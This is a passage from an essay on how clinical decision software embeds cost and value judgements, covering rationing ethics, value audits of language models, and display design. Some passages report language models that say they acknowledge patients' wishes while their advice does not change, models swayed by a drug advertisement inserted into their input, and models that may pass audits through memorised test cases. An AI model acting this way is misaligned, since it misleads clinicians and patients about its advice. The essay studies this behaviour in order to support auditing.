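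Evidence from the INSPIRE trials, which randomised American hospitals, suggests that a more open approach can work. When a physician in an intervention hospital ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic for a patient whose estimated risk of a resistant infection was below 10%, a prompt showed the patient's risk and recommended a standard drug. Physicians could override it for any reason. In *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*, Gohil, Avery and colleagues (2026) analysed the 36,861 patients with cancer, with whom one would expect physicians to be especially cautious. Days of extended-spectrum treatment fell by 27% for pneumonia, 24% for both urinary and abdominal infections, and 17% for skin infections, compared with routine care. Transfers to intensive care, length of stay and deaths in hospital were similar.

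Physicians in the intervention hospitals also received education and feedback on their prescribing, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the prompt. Restraint was also easy to justify here, because fewer than 2% of the patients with pneumonia or abdominal infections whom the software classed as low-risk had either of the two main resistant germs it checked for, and avoiding a broad drug spares the patient its side effects. The INSPIRE results don't show whether physicians would hold back for the sake of strangers when their own patient stood to lose more.

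How much weight those strangers deserve is unsettled. In *Developing moral AI to support antimicrobial decision making*, Bolton, Badea and colleagues (2022) conclude from a utilitarian comparison that one patient's gain could hardly ever outweigh the harm of resistance to everyone else. This seems wrong because it compares the benefit of one course of treatment with the total harm of resistance, when one course adds only a tiny part of that harm and may save a life. They also consider a duty-based view that puts the patient being treated first, and suggest that developers could build in either view. A hospital buying a system should therefore ask which view it uses.

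### The dispute over bedside rationing

Refusing the invented €5,000 therapy is rationing when the patient has a 20% chance of response, but not when she has a 5% chance, because then it would on average do her more harm than good. Hurst and Danis (2007) make the same distinction in *A Framework for Rationing by Clinical Judgment*, but it is harder to see in a real hospital. Magnus and Rizk, in *Professional Judgment and Justice*, describe an 84-year-old man with a failing heart and kidneys whose family asks for surgery. His doctors' estimates of the chance of prolonging his life range from 5% to 20%, and the surgeons decline because the burdens outweigh the benefits. Nobody calls this rationing, although it clearly involves value judgements. An intensive care unit that turned him away on the same grounds would normally have to follow a formal procedure.

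Individual physicians commonly ration care, often without telling the patient. De Ruijter, Lingsma and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands*, surveyed hospital physicians in internal medicine. Of the 203 who completed the survey, 64% had prescribed a cheaper treatment when a more effective one was available. Among those asked whether they told the patient, 24% said never and 12% said always. Only 18% of the physicians invited took part, so the percentages are rough, but the practice seems unlikely to be rare. Patients can't give informed consent to a less effective treatment if they don't know that a more effective one is available.

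Rosoff (2017), in *Who Should Ration?*, adds two objections based on the case of Mr J., a homeless Black man of 58 who gets most of his dialysis through a hospital's emergency department. His physicians consider this a waste and want to stop the dialysis, although he wants to go on living as he does. Rosoff doubts that they would call it a waste as openly if the patient were a rich white man. He also points out that stopping would help no one else, because no other patient is waiting for the money saved, whereas a liver that a transplant programme withholds from one patient goes to another.

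Hurst and Danis accept that bias is a danger but think rationing at the bedside is unavoidable, since no rule covers every case and no system can pay for every tiny benefit. They give six conditions for making it fair. Physicians should reason from general principles of justice, leave room for differences between patients, and apply the same process every time. Patients and payers should be able to inspect the process, and it should be reviewed regularly. Finally, rationing should take place in a closed system, where a patient who gives something up could benefit when others do the same. Mr J.'s physicians would fail to meet at least this last condition.

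Software can easily apply the same process every time, and its owner can publish and review the rule. Leaving room for individual differences is harder, and if savings go into a general budget, no software can create a closed system.

Including a cost term in the cut-off also changes who does the rationing. De Ruijter and colleagues use a definition from Ubel and Goold, under which a physician rations at the bedside if he withholds something he believes is best for the patient, does so mainly for someone else's financial benefit, and could have provided it. A physician who never thinks of the therapy because the system doesn't suggest it for the patient with a 20% chance isn't trying to save anyone money, so by this definition he hasn't rationed. The patient still goes without, because of the value chosen by whoever entered k. A medical ethicist interviewed for *Ethical implications of AI-driven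 clinical decision support systems on healthcare resource allocation* (2024) warned of rationing "under the guise of 'optimization'", and a cost term inside a clinical cut-off would fit that description.

### Giving public reasons

The best-known answer to secret rationing comes from Norman Daniels and James Sabin, who call it accountability for reasonableness. People with different moral views may never agree on the right price for a year of life, so they ask for a fair procedure. As Heinrichs sets it out, there are four requirements:

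- **Publicity:** the limits on care and the reasons for them are open to everyone.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on how to meet varied needs with limited money.
- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge a decision, and the rule can change with new evidence or arguments.
- **Regulation:** somebody makes sure that the other three requirements are met.

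For the invented therapy, publicity would mean announcing that the software suggests it only above a 27.3% chance of response, that the threshold would be 9.1% if cost were ignored, and that the payer values a QALY at €50,000. A physician could then tell the patient with a 20% chance of response what she is missing and how to appeal. Publicity is awkward for the high-or-low antibiotic display. A hospital could publish the cut-off and its purpose, but physicians who knew that the display left out a number would probably ask for it.

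Relevance has drawn the most criticism. The philosopher Alex Friedman objects that reasonable people disagree about whether a patient's age should count at all, and that those who agree on the reasons may still give them different weights. Gabriele Badano objects to cost-effectiveness itself, because it adds up units of health instead of considering what each person could reasonably reject. In his view, the 20 QALYs gained elsewhere wouldn't by themselves justify taking 9.8 from the 200 patients. Heinrichs makes the more practical objection that good reasons can have unequal effects nobody intended, as the kidney case shows. He would require institutions to measure those effects before calling their reasons acceptable. This is the most useful amendment for software, since testing a rule on past records takes little effort.

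### Is one rule fairer than many physicians?

The best argument for a uniform rule comes from liver transplantation. Transplant physicians in the United States used to plead for their own patients, and there were significant racial and ethnic disparities among those who received organs. Then the MELD score began to set priority by a few blood tests. Rosoff credits it with nearly eliminating subjective discrimination, because it left physicians little room to argue harder for some patients than for others. Physicians' judgments vary partly with how likeable, articulate or familiar a patient is, and a formula based only on blood values excludes those traits.

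J. Bradley Segal argues more broadly in Harvard Medical School's *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?* that it shouldn't matter whether a neurologist or an emergency physician happens to see the patient. An algorithm could apply the same rule to both, notify patients that care is being rationed, and include a procedure for appeals. Segal cautions that the technology would have to mature first. But he is too optimistic in suggesting that algorithms make the rules of rationing explicit, because that happens only if someone publishes the rules.

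A uniform rule, however, takes away the second opinion. If one physician doesn't mention a costly injection, the patient may find another who does, but if every practice in town uses the same software, the second physician is likely to see the same proposal. A wrong value of H in the software also harms every practice's patients, whereas a physician who overestimates a drug's side effects harms only his own. Uniformity also applies one contested answer about the value of health to everyone. For antibiotics there is a medical objection as well, since Bolton and colleagues note that uniform treatment itself promotes resistance.

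On balance, a published rule is fairer than physicians' private habits if physicians can override it, someone checks the results by patient group, and the savings go to other patients. MELD comes close to this because its formula is public and the organs come from a shared pool. A secret rule is much harder to defend, even if it treats similar patients alike, because patients can't object to it.

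A possible compromise is to use two thresholds. *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* (2013) describes a proposal by Quanstrum and Hayward under which guidelines recommend treatment above the upper threshold, advise against it below the lower one, and leave the choice between them to the patient's preferences. Their proposal concerned uncertain benefits and harms, but a hospital could also apply it to cost. Between 9.1% and 27.3%, the software would state that the therapy probably helps a little and costs a lot, and make no recommendation. This would cost more than a strict limit and would bring back the problem of the outspoken and the quiet group, unless physicians discussed the therapy with every patient in this range instead of waiting to be asked.

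## Testing which values the software brings to its proposals

An auditor can work backward from a cut-off only if the software has one. A language model that answers in prose has no threshold for the weekly injection and no setting for the price of a year of life. Its leanings come from its training and the system prompt, and reading the prompt reveals only some of them. The auditor therefore has to run test cases through the software and compare the answers, and can do so before any clinician sees the software.

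### Changing one thing at a time

In the basic test, the auditor keeps the medical facts of a case fixed and changes one other feature. For the invented woman with diabetes, the auditor could ask the software to choose between the cheap tablet and the injection, listing the tablet first in half the runs and second in the rest. If the software's preference for the tablet differs between the two halves by more than chance would explain, the order of the options influences the proposal.

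Some changes ought to alter the proposal. The auditor should decide which ones before the test, because almost any result can look reasonable afterwards.

| What changes | Example | How the proposal should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | The injection comes first instead of second | Not at all |
| Stated preference | The woman says she dreads needles | Move towards the tablet |
| Assigned role | The system prompt mentions an insurer instead of a physician | Open to dispute, but the hospital should know by how much it shifts |
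| Patient group | The record adds that she is homeless, or gives her ethnicity | Only for a medical or practical reason, such as a drug that needs a refrigerator |
| Cost instruction | The system prompt asks for restraint in spending | Drop care of little value and keep the rest |
| Advertisement | A labelled advertisement for the injection precedes the question | Not at all |

The role is the hardest to judge. The growth-hormone case showed how easily a user can assign the software a role, and the software may also respond to who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 41 language models on 19 mental health cases, compared the treatments the models recommended when the asker was a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. The paper acknowledges that an audit can't settle whether the recommendation should depend on the asker. A patient's mother probably needs a plainer explanation than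 a psychiatrist does, but it's hard to see why the recommended drug should differ.

Software that runs on fixed rules gives the same output every time, so one run per version is enough. Language models generate text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so the auditor has to repeat each question. Suppose the software proposes the tablet in 62 of 100 runs when the tablet is listed first and in 48 of 100 when it is listed second. The difference is 14 percentage points, but with so few runs the true effect could plausibly be anything from almost zero to 28 points. It also helps to run the unchanged version twice to see how often answers differ by chance.

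More runs only make the result for this one woman more precise. To learn how the software behaves in general, the auditor needs many different cases. If the budget is limited, the auditor usually learns more from extra cases than from extra repetitions.

### Fifty dilemmas, 25 physicians and 12 models

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on cases where physicians can reasonably disagree. Its instrument, ValuePrism, uses four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). These principles often conflict, and medical ethics has no official ranking of them.

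Each of the 50 cases has two options, and neither is better on every principle. In one case, the physician must either hold a psychiatric patient against his will or let him go. Holding him serves his interests and prevents harm but goes against autonomy and justice. A language model drafted the cases from published ones, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 candidates and edited about half of the rest. Twenty-five American physicians each answered every case once. Twelve language models each answered every case ten times, with the options in random order.

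To infer priorities from these choices, the researchers first gave each option a score on each principle: +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's scores from the first's gives four differences, Δ, which describe what is at stake in the case. They then assumed that the probability p of choosing the first option depends on these differences:

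ln(p / (1 − p)) = w<sub>A</sub>Δ<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub>Δ<sub>B</sub> + w<sub>N</sub>Δ<sub>N</sub> + w<sub>J</sub>Δ<sub>J</sub>

The left side is the logit, the logarithm of the odds. The four weights w show how strongly each principle influences the decision, and a computer looks for the weights that best fit the choices in all 50 cases.

Suppose holding the patient scores −1 on autonomy, +1 on beneficence, +1 on nonmaleficence and −1 on justice, while letting him go scores +1 on autonomy and 0 on the rest. The differences are −2, +1, +1 and −1. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the right side comes to −1.0 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4, which corresponds to a 40% chance of choosing to hold him.

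The last step turns the weights into shares that add up to 100%. The researchers divided each weight by 0.262, took the exponential and divided that by the sum of the four exponentials. They chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. The invented weights become 42% for autonomy, 29% for beneficence, 20% for nonmaleficence and 9% for justice.

These shares depend on how consistently someone applies their priorities, as well as on the priorities themselves. If someone kept the same relative priorities but applied them more consistently, so that all four weights doubled, the share for autonomy would rise from 42% to 58%. It is therefore safer to compare a model with individual physicians, who also gave one definite answer per case, than to treat its share as the exact importance of a principle.

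Each model rarely changed its answer to a case. For 11 of the 12, the typical case produced the same answer all ten times. But the physicians often disagreed with one another. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of their votes. In a typical case they split about 18 to 7, so two physicians picked at random from the panel would give different advice 42% of the time. The models' answers were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

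This stability doesn't seem to come from the exact wording of the cases. When the researchers paraphrased the value-laden sentences for three models, fewer than 9% of the answers changed, compared with 3% when they reran the original text. Reversing the ethical content of those sentences changed 23%. Chandak and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the models respond to values, but an auditor would want to look individually at the cases behind the 77% of answers that didn't change.

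Eight of the 12 models fell within the range around the physicians' pooled priorities that contained 95% of individual physicians. The other four were GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They gave autonomy a weight of between 6.1% and 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the pooled physicians. OpenAI partly funded the study, but this is unlikely to have biased the result in its favor, since its model was one of the four outliers.

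The models' distances from the panel are more reliable findings than their rankings of the four principles. When other physicians rescored the options, they agreed with the original scores only 70% of the time. With the new scores, the same models were closest to and furthest from the panel, but only two of the 12 kept their complete ranking. The panel was also small, and the researchers recruited it mainly through academic medical centres in one country. Physicians elsewhere may care less about autonomy.

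### Why consistency matters more than the average

A consistent model can apply one side of a contested judgement to every patient. Suppose 1,000 hypothetical patients all face a dilemma on which a panel of physicians splits 18 to 7. If each patient sees one physician from the panel, about 720 will get one recommendation and 280 the other. If all the physicians follow the same model, all 1,000 patients will probably get the same recommendation. Consistency is still usually desirable in software, and random advice about involuntary treatment would be alarming.

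For this reason, it isn't very reassuring that most models fall within the physicians' range. Physicians in that range can be quite opinionated, so a hospital that installs such a model in effect sends every patient to the same opinionated physician. Nobody decided that one view should apply to all 1,000 patients, and asking the model again won't produce a second opinion.

The 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. A hospital could therefore show clinicians the answers of several models, which would at least help them recognise a dilemma. This costs more and takes longer than using one model. Chandak and colleagues also point out that choosing the models and how to weigh their answers involves a value judgement too.

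A single model that explains both sides can still give one-sided advice. The models in the study usually mentioned the principles in favour of each option before recommending one, but they recommended the same option every time. A balanced explanation is therefore poor evidence of balanced advice, and an auditor should count how often the model recommends each option instead of judging its explanations.

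### Does a patient's stated preference change the proposal?

If a model has fixed leanings, a patient could still correct them by saying what she wants. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested this by adding one of 12 patient statements to a case and comparing the results with a control version that had none. In one version the patient says, "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." In others she wants to live as long as possible whatever the side effects, needs a cheaper treatment or prefers natural remedies. Each of the four models rated how aggressive its own recommendation was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5.

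The ratings in the control version show where a model starts when it has no information about the patient's wishes. Basu's sensitivity index then measures how far a statement moves the rating, as a share of the largest possible move:

index = |rating with the statement − rating without it| / 4

GPT-5.2 rated its default recommendation for a heart patient at 4. Suppose the rating falls to 3 when she asks for the safest option. The index for that statement is then |3 − 4| / 4 = 0.25. If six of the 12 statements change the rating by one point and the other six don't change it, the average index is 0.125.

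| Model | Default aggressiveness (1 to 5) | Average index | Average move in points | Statements that moved the rating the expected way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.156 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.274 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.177 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.130 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |

The last column covers only eight statements because the other four, such as a wish for a simple plan, don't clearly call for more or less aggressive treatment.

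Basu writes that the ratings moved by 3% to 7% of the maximum, but the paper's index ranges from 0.13 to 0.27, or 13% to 27%. Basu probably divided by four twice, which would produce the smaller figures, so the larger ones appear to be correct.

Even those rest on very little evidence. The comparison used two cases, a cancer patient on chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder, and each model was given each version only once. The models also rated their own proposals. Two models could propose the same treatment and rate it 2 and 4, and the difference in defaults would then come from how they use the scale. To rule this out, clinicians would have to rate the proposals without knowing which model wrote each one.

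The index is also hard to compare between models. A model that starts at 2 can become only one point more conservative, while one that starts at 4 can become three points more conservative. A low index isn't always a failing, because a patient who mildly prefers fewer side effects shouldn't necessarily get a radically different treatment.

The most useful result, which doesn't depend on exact numbers, is that all four models reported acknowledging the patient's wishes in every version that included any, even when the rating stayed the same or moved the wrong way. A hospital shouldn't accept such an assurance in place of a test. Basu also tried six changes to the prompt on GPT-5.2. The best two, a table scoring each treatment against the patient's wishes and a request that the model first disclose its leanings, raised the number of statements with the expected effect from four to five out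 of eight. With a single case, that improvement could easily be chance.

Gemini 3 Pro was one of the two models closest to the physicians in ValuePrism, but it responded least to patients in this study. The two studies are too different to support a firm conclusion. An auditor should still test both how closely a model matches physicians and how much it responds to patients, because a model can share the average physician's priorities and still fail a patient whose priorities are unusual.

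### What the proposals would cost

Tendencies that look harmless in one case can be expensive across a hospital. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) describes an October 2026 study in *NEJM AI*. The researchers gave 20 general-purpose language models 200 anonymised notes from outpatient and emergency visits and asked each for a care plan. Other language models then extracted the orders from these plans and from the treating physicians' plans, and the researchers priced both sets at 2026 Medicare rates.

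The models' plans cost $314 per visit on average, and the physicians' plans cost $97. Averages for individual models ranged from $209 to $599. Diagnostic tests accounted for $105 of the $217 difference. The physicians ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits, and the models added tests in 45% to 79% of those, depending on the model. Typical additions were a blood count, a metabolic panel, and thyroid and cholesterol tests. The models also recommended prescriptions and referrals to specialists two to five times as often as the physicians did.

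*Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) compares what the recommended care would have cost, since nobody carried out these plans. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the software. The physicians had examined the patients and could rule out things that the notes didn't mention, and a note may leave out a test that the physician ordered. Not all the extra care was wasteful, either, since nearly a fifth of the models' plans followed guidelines and caught something the physician had missed. But to explain the whole difference, these objections would have to account for more than two-thirds of the cost of the models' plans, which seems unlikely.

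The researchers also told the models to be conscious of cost, or even extremely unwilling to spend money. Both instructions made the plans cheaper, but neither removed all of the excess cost. A hospital that adds such a sentence to its system prompt can't assume that this solves the problem. The sentence may also create a new problem, because "cost-conscious" doesn't specify a price per QALY and so leaves the model to determine which care isn't worth the money. An auditor should run the same cases with and without the sentence and check which care is dropped, because the total bill doesn't show whether the model left out a dispensable cholesterol test or a scan that would have found a tumour.

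The physicians' average isn't the correct amount of care either, because it includes their own habits, such as withholding a better drug without telling the patient. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) argues that models' stances on medication wouldn't differ so widely between developers if they simply reflected the clinical evidence, and the same reasoning applies to the wide range between models here. At most one of the 20 average bills can be right, and a hospital's choice of model affects how much it spends.

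### An advertisement above the question

The opioid alert was detectable because its menu contradicted a guideline. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai tested an influence that produces no such contradiction. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that they gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians, either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, with everything else unchanged. In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs.

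Across the study's 258,559 responses, the advertisement raised the share that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%, so almost one in five answers that would have named another drug switched to the advertised one. Jeannot (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* that the increase exceeded 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models, ranged from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models, and was not clearly present in the three most advanced Claude models. In four combinations of model and case, the share rose from 0% to 100%. Two of those involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure.

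The advertisements shifted the models' choices among acceptable treatments but didn't lead them to recommend unproven supplements or clearly inferior drugs, so a check against guidelines would find nothing wrong. The models' explanations don't help much either, because only 29.9% of free-text answers mentioned the advertisement. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for the other answers.

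The experiment is convincing about the models because it changed only one thing, but it is less informative about products. Omar's team placed the advertisement inside the text that the model processed, while a company could show advertisements beside the answer and keep them out of the model's input. The researchers didn't test specialised medical tools, and used only one advertisement and one question per conversation. The question still matters in practice because companies such as OpenAI have begun to put advertising on their platforms, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Arzneimittelwerbung beeinflusst Therapieempfehlungen von KI-Chatbots* (2026). A buyer should ask the vendor whether sponsored text can reach the model, and test the product regardless of the answer.

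Software that carries no advertisements can still be influenced by marketing. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, reports on a study in *Nature Health* in which five models favoured familiar brands over products with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, their choices would have raised spending on medicines substantially. Presumably the training data contain more text about well-known brands, so the preference can arise without any company paying for it. *Curbside Chatbots* warns that a model can become "an unwitting sales representative for a particular manufacturer". Asking about the same drug under its brand name and its generic name tests for this preference.

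### The same case with a different patient

An auditor can test whether software treats groups differently by changing the patient's ethnicity, income or housing while keeping the illness the same. The largest such test that Basu discusses, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), covered 1.7 million model outputs. Cases with certain labels for race, housing or sexual orientation received systematically different recommendations.

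With so many outputs, a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to establish whether a particular difference is unjust, since a homeless patient may need a treatment that requires no refrigerator, or a hospital bed because he can't recover at home. One way to avoid this difficulty is to change traits that have little to do with the illness. *Robust or Suggestible?* describes a test in which two models predicted drug side effects for invented people who differed in traits such as education and marital status. Even education could be relevant, though, since it might affect whether someone takes a drug as directed.

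The auditor can't identify the disadvantaged group just by counting which one gets less care, because a group that the software sends for unnecessary invasive procedures is at a disadvantage too. The number of groups the auditor compares also matters. With 20 labels and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, one label will on average appear to make a difference even if none does.

Swapping labels only tests whether the software responds to a patient's identity, so it can miss other kinds of unequal treatment. In the invented practices with 1,000 diabetes patients, all 200 newcomers went without the injection because their records were incomplete. If an auditor had added "recently moved to the area" to a complete record, the proposal would have stayed the same and the software would have passed. The auditor therefore also needs the run on past records, with their gaps left in.

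Basu distinguishes between who a patient is and what she wants, and a good audit would combine the two. It would have patients from different groups make the same request, such as for the safest option, and check whether the proposal changes equally for each group. If it changes less for homeless patients, the software gives their requests less weight, even if its default proposals are identical for everyone.

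### The "Values In the Model" label

Few hospitals will run all these tests themselves. In 2026, the RAISE Symposium on responsible AI in health care proposed in *NEJM AI* that clinical software carry a "Values In the Model" label, similar to a nutrition label. It would show, for instance, whether a system tends to favour aggressive or conservative treatment, and whether it puts a patient's autonomy before preventing harm.

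The proposal's example is a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. Software from a hospital that earns money on each procedure recommends an MRI scan to rule out rare but serious causes. Software tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. A physician could defend either recommendation, so she has no reason to suspect that money influenced the one she sees.

On the label, the developer would disclose any deliberate tuning, such as training a system to recommend more procedures. The rest of the label would report results from tests on a large library of cases in which values conflict. Clinicians, patients, insurers and others would answer the same cases, and the label would compare the software's answers with each group's. An invented label for the hospital's system might read: "Recommends a scan in 80% of back-pain test cases; physicians 35%, patients 50%, insurers 15%." This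 would give the physician a reason to reconsider the MRI.

Such a library needs far more people than the 25 physicians in ValuePrism. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) calls for an international effort to collect decisions from professionals and lay people across many clinical situations, covering both what they do and what they think they should do. The difference matters because a label based only on what physicians do would make their current habits, including any biases, the standard.

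Basu's limited results suggest that one score per system won't be enough. GPT-5.2 rated its default at 4 for the heart patient and 3 for the cancer patient, and the average of 3.5 describes neither. The labels would also go out of date quickly, because each new version of a model needs new tests. Once the test cases have circulated online, developers' training data may include them, and a model may then score well because it has memorized them.

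A label can't show why a system favors some options over others. Software may rarely recommend scans for back pain because good evidence shows that most are useless, or because an insurer wants to save money, and the test results would look the same. The developer's disclosure is supposed to explain the reason, but it may not be reliable. Practice Fusion and Purdue, for example, declared in writing that their alert would follow national guidelines.

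The label also describes the system as tested, and may no longer apply if the hospital adds a sentence about costs to the system prompt or connects the model to the hospital's list of preferred drugs. Buyers should therefore use the label to narrow the choice of products, then repeat the most important tests on the version they have configured. Even an accurate label covers only what the software proposes, and whether the man with back pain gets his scan still depends on how his physician responds to the proposal.

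## Deciding how many options to show and whether to preselect one

A hospital can often decide how many options its software shows and whether one is preselected. For the hypothetical woman with diabetes, it could arrange the screen in five ways.

| Arrangement | Her physician sees | What speaks for it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option | "Add the tablet" | Quick to read, and enough if one treatment is clearly best | He doesn't think of the injection |
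| Short list | Tablet and injection in the same format | Reminds him of both | The equal format hides a real difference |
| Ranked list | Tablet first, injection second | Passes on expert judgement about which is better | The ranking includes costs or values he can't see |
| Preselected option | Both drugs, with the tablet ticked | Saves work and prevents forgetting | He signs out of habit |
| Active choice | Both drugs, no tick, and he must pick one | Somebody decides for this patient | He clicks anything to get to the next screen |

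The arrangements can overlap, since a ranked list may also have one option preselected. Showing a single recommendation can affect how US regulators classify the software.

### Whether a second option helps or paralyses

*Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives* (Redelmeier and Shafir, 1995) offers an influential argument for showing fewer options. Redelmeier and Shafir mailed a case to family physicians in Ontario, and the 287 who replied had to decide whether to start a new drug for a patient with osteoarthritis and chronic hip pain. When only one drug was available, 72% of physicians prescribed it, but when they could choose between two similar drugs, only 53% prescribed either.

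Some physicians might reasonably prefer the second drug to the first, but it makes less sense for the second drug to make "no drug" more attractive, because that option hasn't changed. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that some physicians found it hard to choose between the drugs and avoided the choice by prescribing neither. They found a similar effect when neurologists and neurosurgeons had to set priorities for artery surgery while operating rooms were scarce. But they also described such effects as "often mild", according to Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*.

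A later attempt to repeat the hip result failed. In *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, Roswarski and Murray (2006) report that 54.5% of physicians in Indiana prescribed when they had one drug to consider and 56.0% when they had two. They argue that teaching protects physicians from the bias, because only those who didn't supervise students were more likely to put off the decision when they saw two drugs. The evidence for this is weak, since dividing 192 physicians into subgroups after finding no overall effect can easily produce such a pattern by chance.

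In November 2025, Altinger, Maher and colleagues, in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, reported the opposite of the 1995 finding. They randomly assigned 402 US primary care physicians from an online panel to see either one alternative to the existing plan or several. Each physician answered two cases:

- **Hip osteoarthritis:** an updated version of the 1995 case. The existing plan was to refer the patient to a surgeon, and the alternatives added a new anti-inflammatory painkiller to the referral. With one painkiller on offer, 57.5% of physicians added it. With two on offer, 67.8% added one of them.
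- **Back pain:** the patient wanted three more days of the opioid oxycodone, and an alert suggested anti-inflammatory painkillers instead. With one suggestion, 30.5% of physicians switched. With two, three or four suggestions, 56.4% did.

Across both cases, the share choosing an alternative rose from 44% to 62%. Showing more than two options made no clear difference. In the back-pain case, 55.2% switched when shown two painkillers, 58.8% when shown three and 55.2% when shown four.

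In the 1995 study, the share that prescribed nothing was 28% with one drug available and 47% with two. Altinger and colleagues misreport these figures as a fall from 47% to 28% in the share choosing an alternative. Co-author Collins quotes the original figures correctly in *More options, more action* (2025). The mistake doesn't affect the new results.

Careless answers alone are unlikely to explain the new result. A physician who clicks at random picks an alternative half the time if there is one and two-thirds of the time if there are two. If every physician had done this, adding a second painkiller would have raised the share choosing an alternative by only 17 percentage points, but in the back-pain case it rose by about 25. The researchers had also removed 49 people who answered too fast or failed attention checks.

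Personal preference is harder to exclude. The researchers drew each physician's painkillers at random from a longer list and consider the findings independent of preferences. However, two randomly drawn drugs are more likely than one to include a drug the physician likes. If this were the main reason, three or four drugs should have worked even better. They didn't, but each of those groups had fewer than 70 physicians, so the trial could have missed a moderate increase.

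Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians sort the options into groups, so one painkiller against one opioid looks like an even choice, while two painkillers against one opioid look more like advice to avoid the opioid. They cite an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which physicians were 11 percentage points less likely to choose aggressive treatments when these shared one line and the preferred treatments each had their own. This would also explain the smaller effect in the hip case, where every option included the referral and there were no opposing groups.

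It doesn't explain why the old and new hip cases point in opposite directions, and the gap between them is too large to be chance alone. The new case specified each drug's dose and frequency, which left the physician less to work out. Physicians may also know more about treating hip osteoarthritis than they did in 1995. In the new trial, 58% of the physicians who saw one alternative were women, compared with 41% of the others. That gap is unusually large for a randomised trial of this size, but it could account for only a small part of the effect, even if women and men prescribe quite differently.

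A hospital therefore has little reason to hide a second good option for fear of confusing physicians. It is less clear whether the 2025 result applies to the woman with diabetes, because its alternatives were all drugs of one class with similar benefits and risks, and the physicians were told to assume equal costs. If physicians take the number of options as a hint, listing two cheap tablets beside one injection could steer them towards the tablets while appearing to give them more choice. Schwartz and Chapman (1999), in *Are More Options Always Better?*, studied 40 trainee physicians and found that adding even an inferior drug to a list could change which of the original drugs they chose.

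### Suggested alternatives in real emergency departments

Altinger also led a trial with real patients, *Behavioural nudges to reduce low-value care for low back pain* (2026), which covered 3,770 visits to eight Australian emergency departments. In some departments, alerts in the health record listed the valid reasons for a spinal scan and suggested alternatives to opioids. With the alerts, 39.4% of patients had a scan without a valid reason, left with an opioid prescription, or both, compared with 35.0% without the alerts.

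With only eight departments, the true effect on the odds could be anything from a 16% reduction to a doubling. The result therefore isn't good evidence that the alerts did harm, but it also doesn't support the idea that a list of alternatives is enough to change prescribing.

Altinger gives two likely reasons for the failure in The Medical Republic's *‘Nudge’ tactics not always useful*. Fewer than half of the clinicians remembered seeing an alert. The alerts also appeared for patients they didn't suit, such as people over 65, for whom anti-inflammatory painkillers can be risky, and people with fractures, who may well need a scan. An online experiment avoids both problems because every participant reads the case and the researchers choose a patient whom the alternatives suit.

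Researchers in an earlier American trial tried to avoid the second problem. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes software that responded when a physician entered a diagnosis such as a cold or bronchitis, which antibiotics rarely help. It offered a list of other medicines and printed advice for the patient, because physicians often prescribe antibiotics to patients who expect to leave with something. The researchers also specified other illnesses that would stop the software's antibiotic warnings from appearing. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) reports that in a small pilot with 28 clinicians, the list of alternatives reduced the odds of an antibiotic prescription by about a third, but the uncertainty ranged from a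 71% reduction to a 58% increase.

### Fixed defaults for every patient

The University of Pennsylvania's switch to generic drugs, which raised generic prescribing from 75% to 98%, is the best-known success of a default in a health record. It is also an unusually easy case. Harrison and Patel (2020), in *Designing Nudges for Success in Health Care*, recommend defaults where physicians and patients have only weak preferences and guidelines clearly favour one option. Few people care whether a tablet carries a brand name, and the active ingredient is the same. The change saves money but is not expected to improve health.

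Patel's team tested another fixed default in a randomised trial at five radiotherapy practices. Patients receiving radiotherapy to relieve symptoms often had daily scans that were unnecessary under national guidelines. When the order form's default was changed to no daily imaging, such imaging fell by an adjusted 18.6 percentage points. The influence was open, since the department had told its physicians about the new default, explained the guidelines and shown them their own figures.

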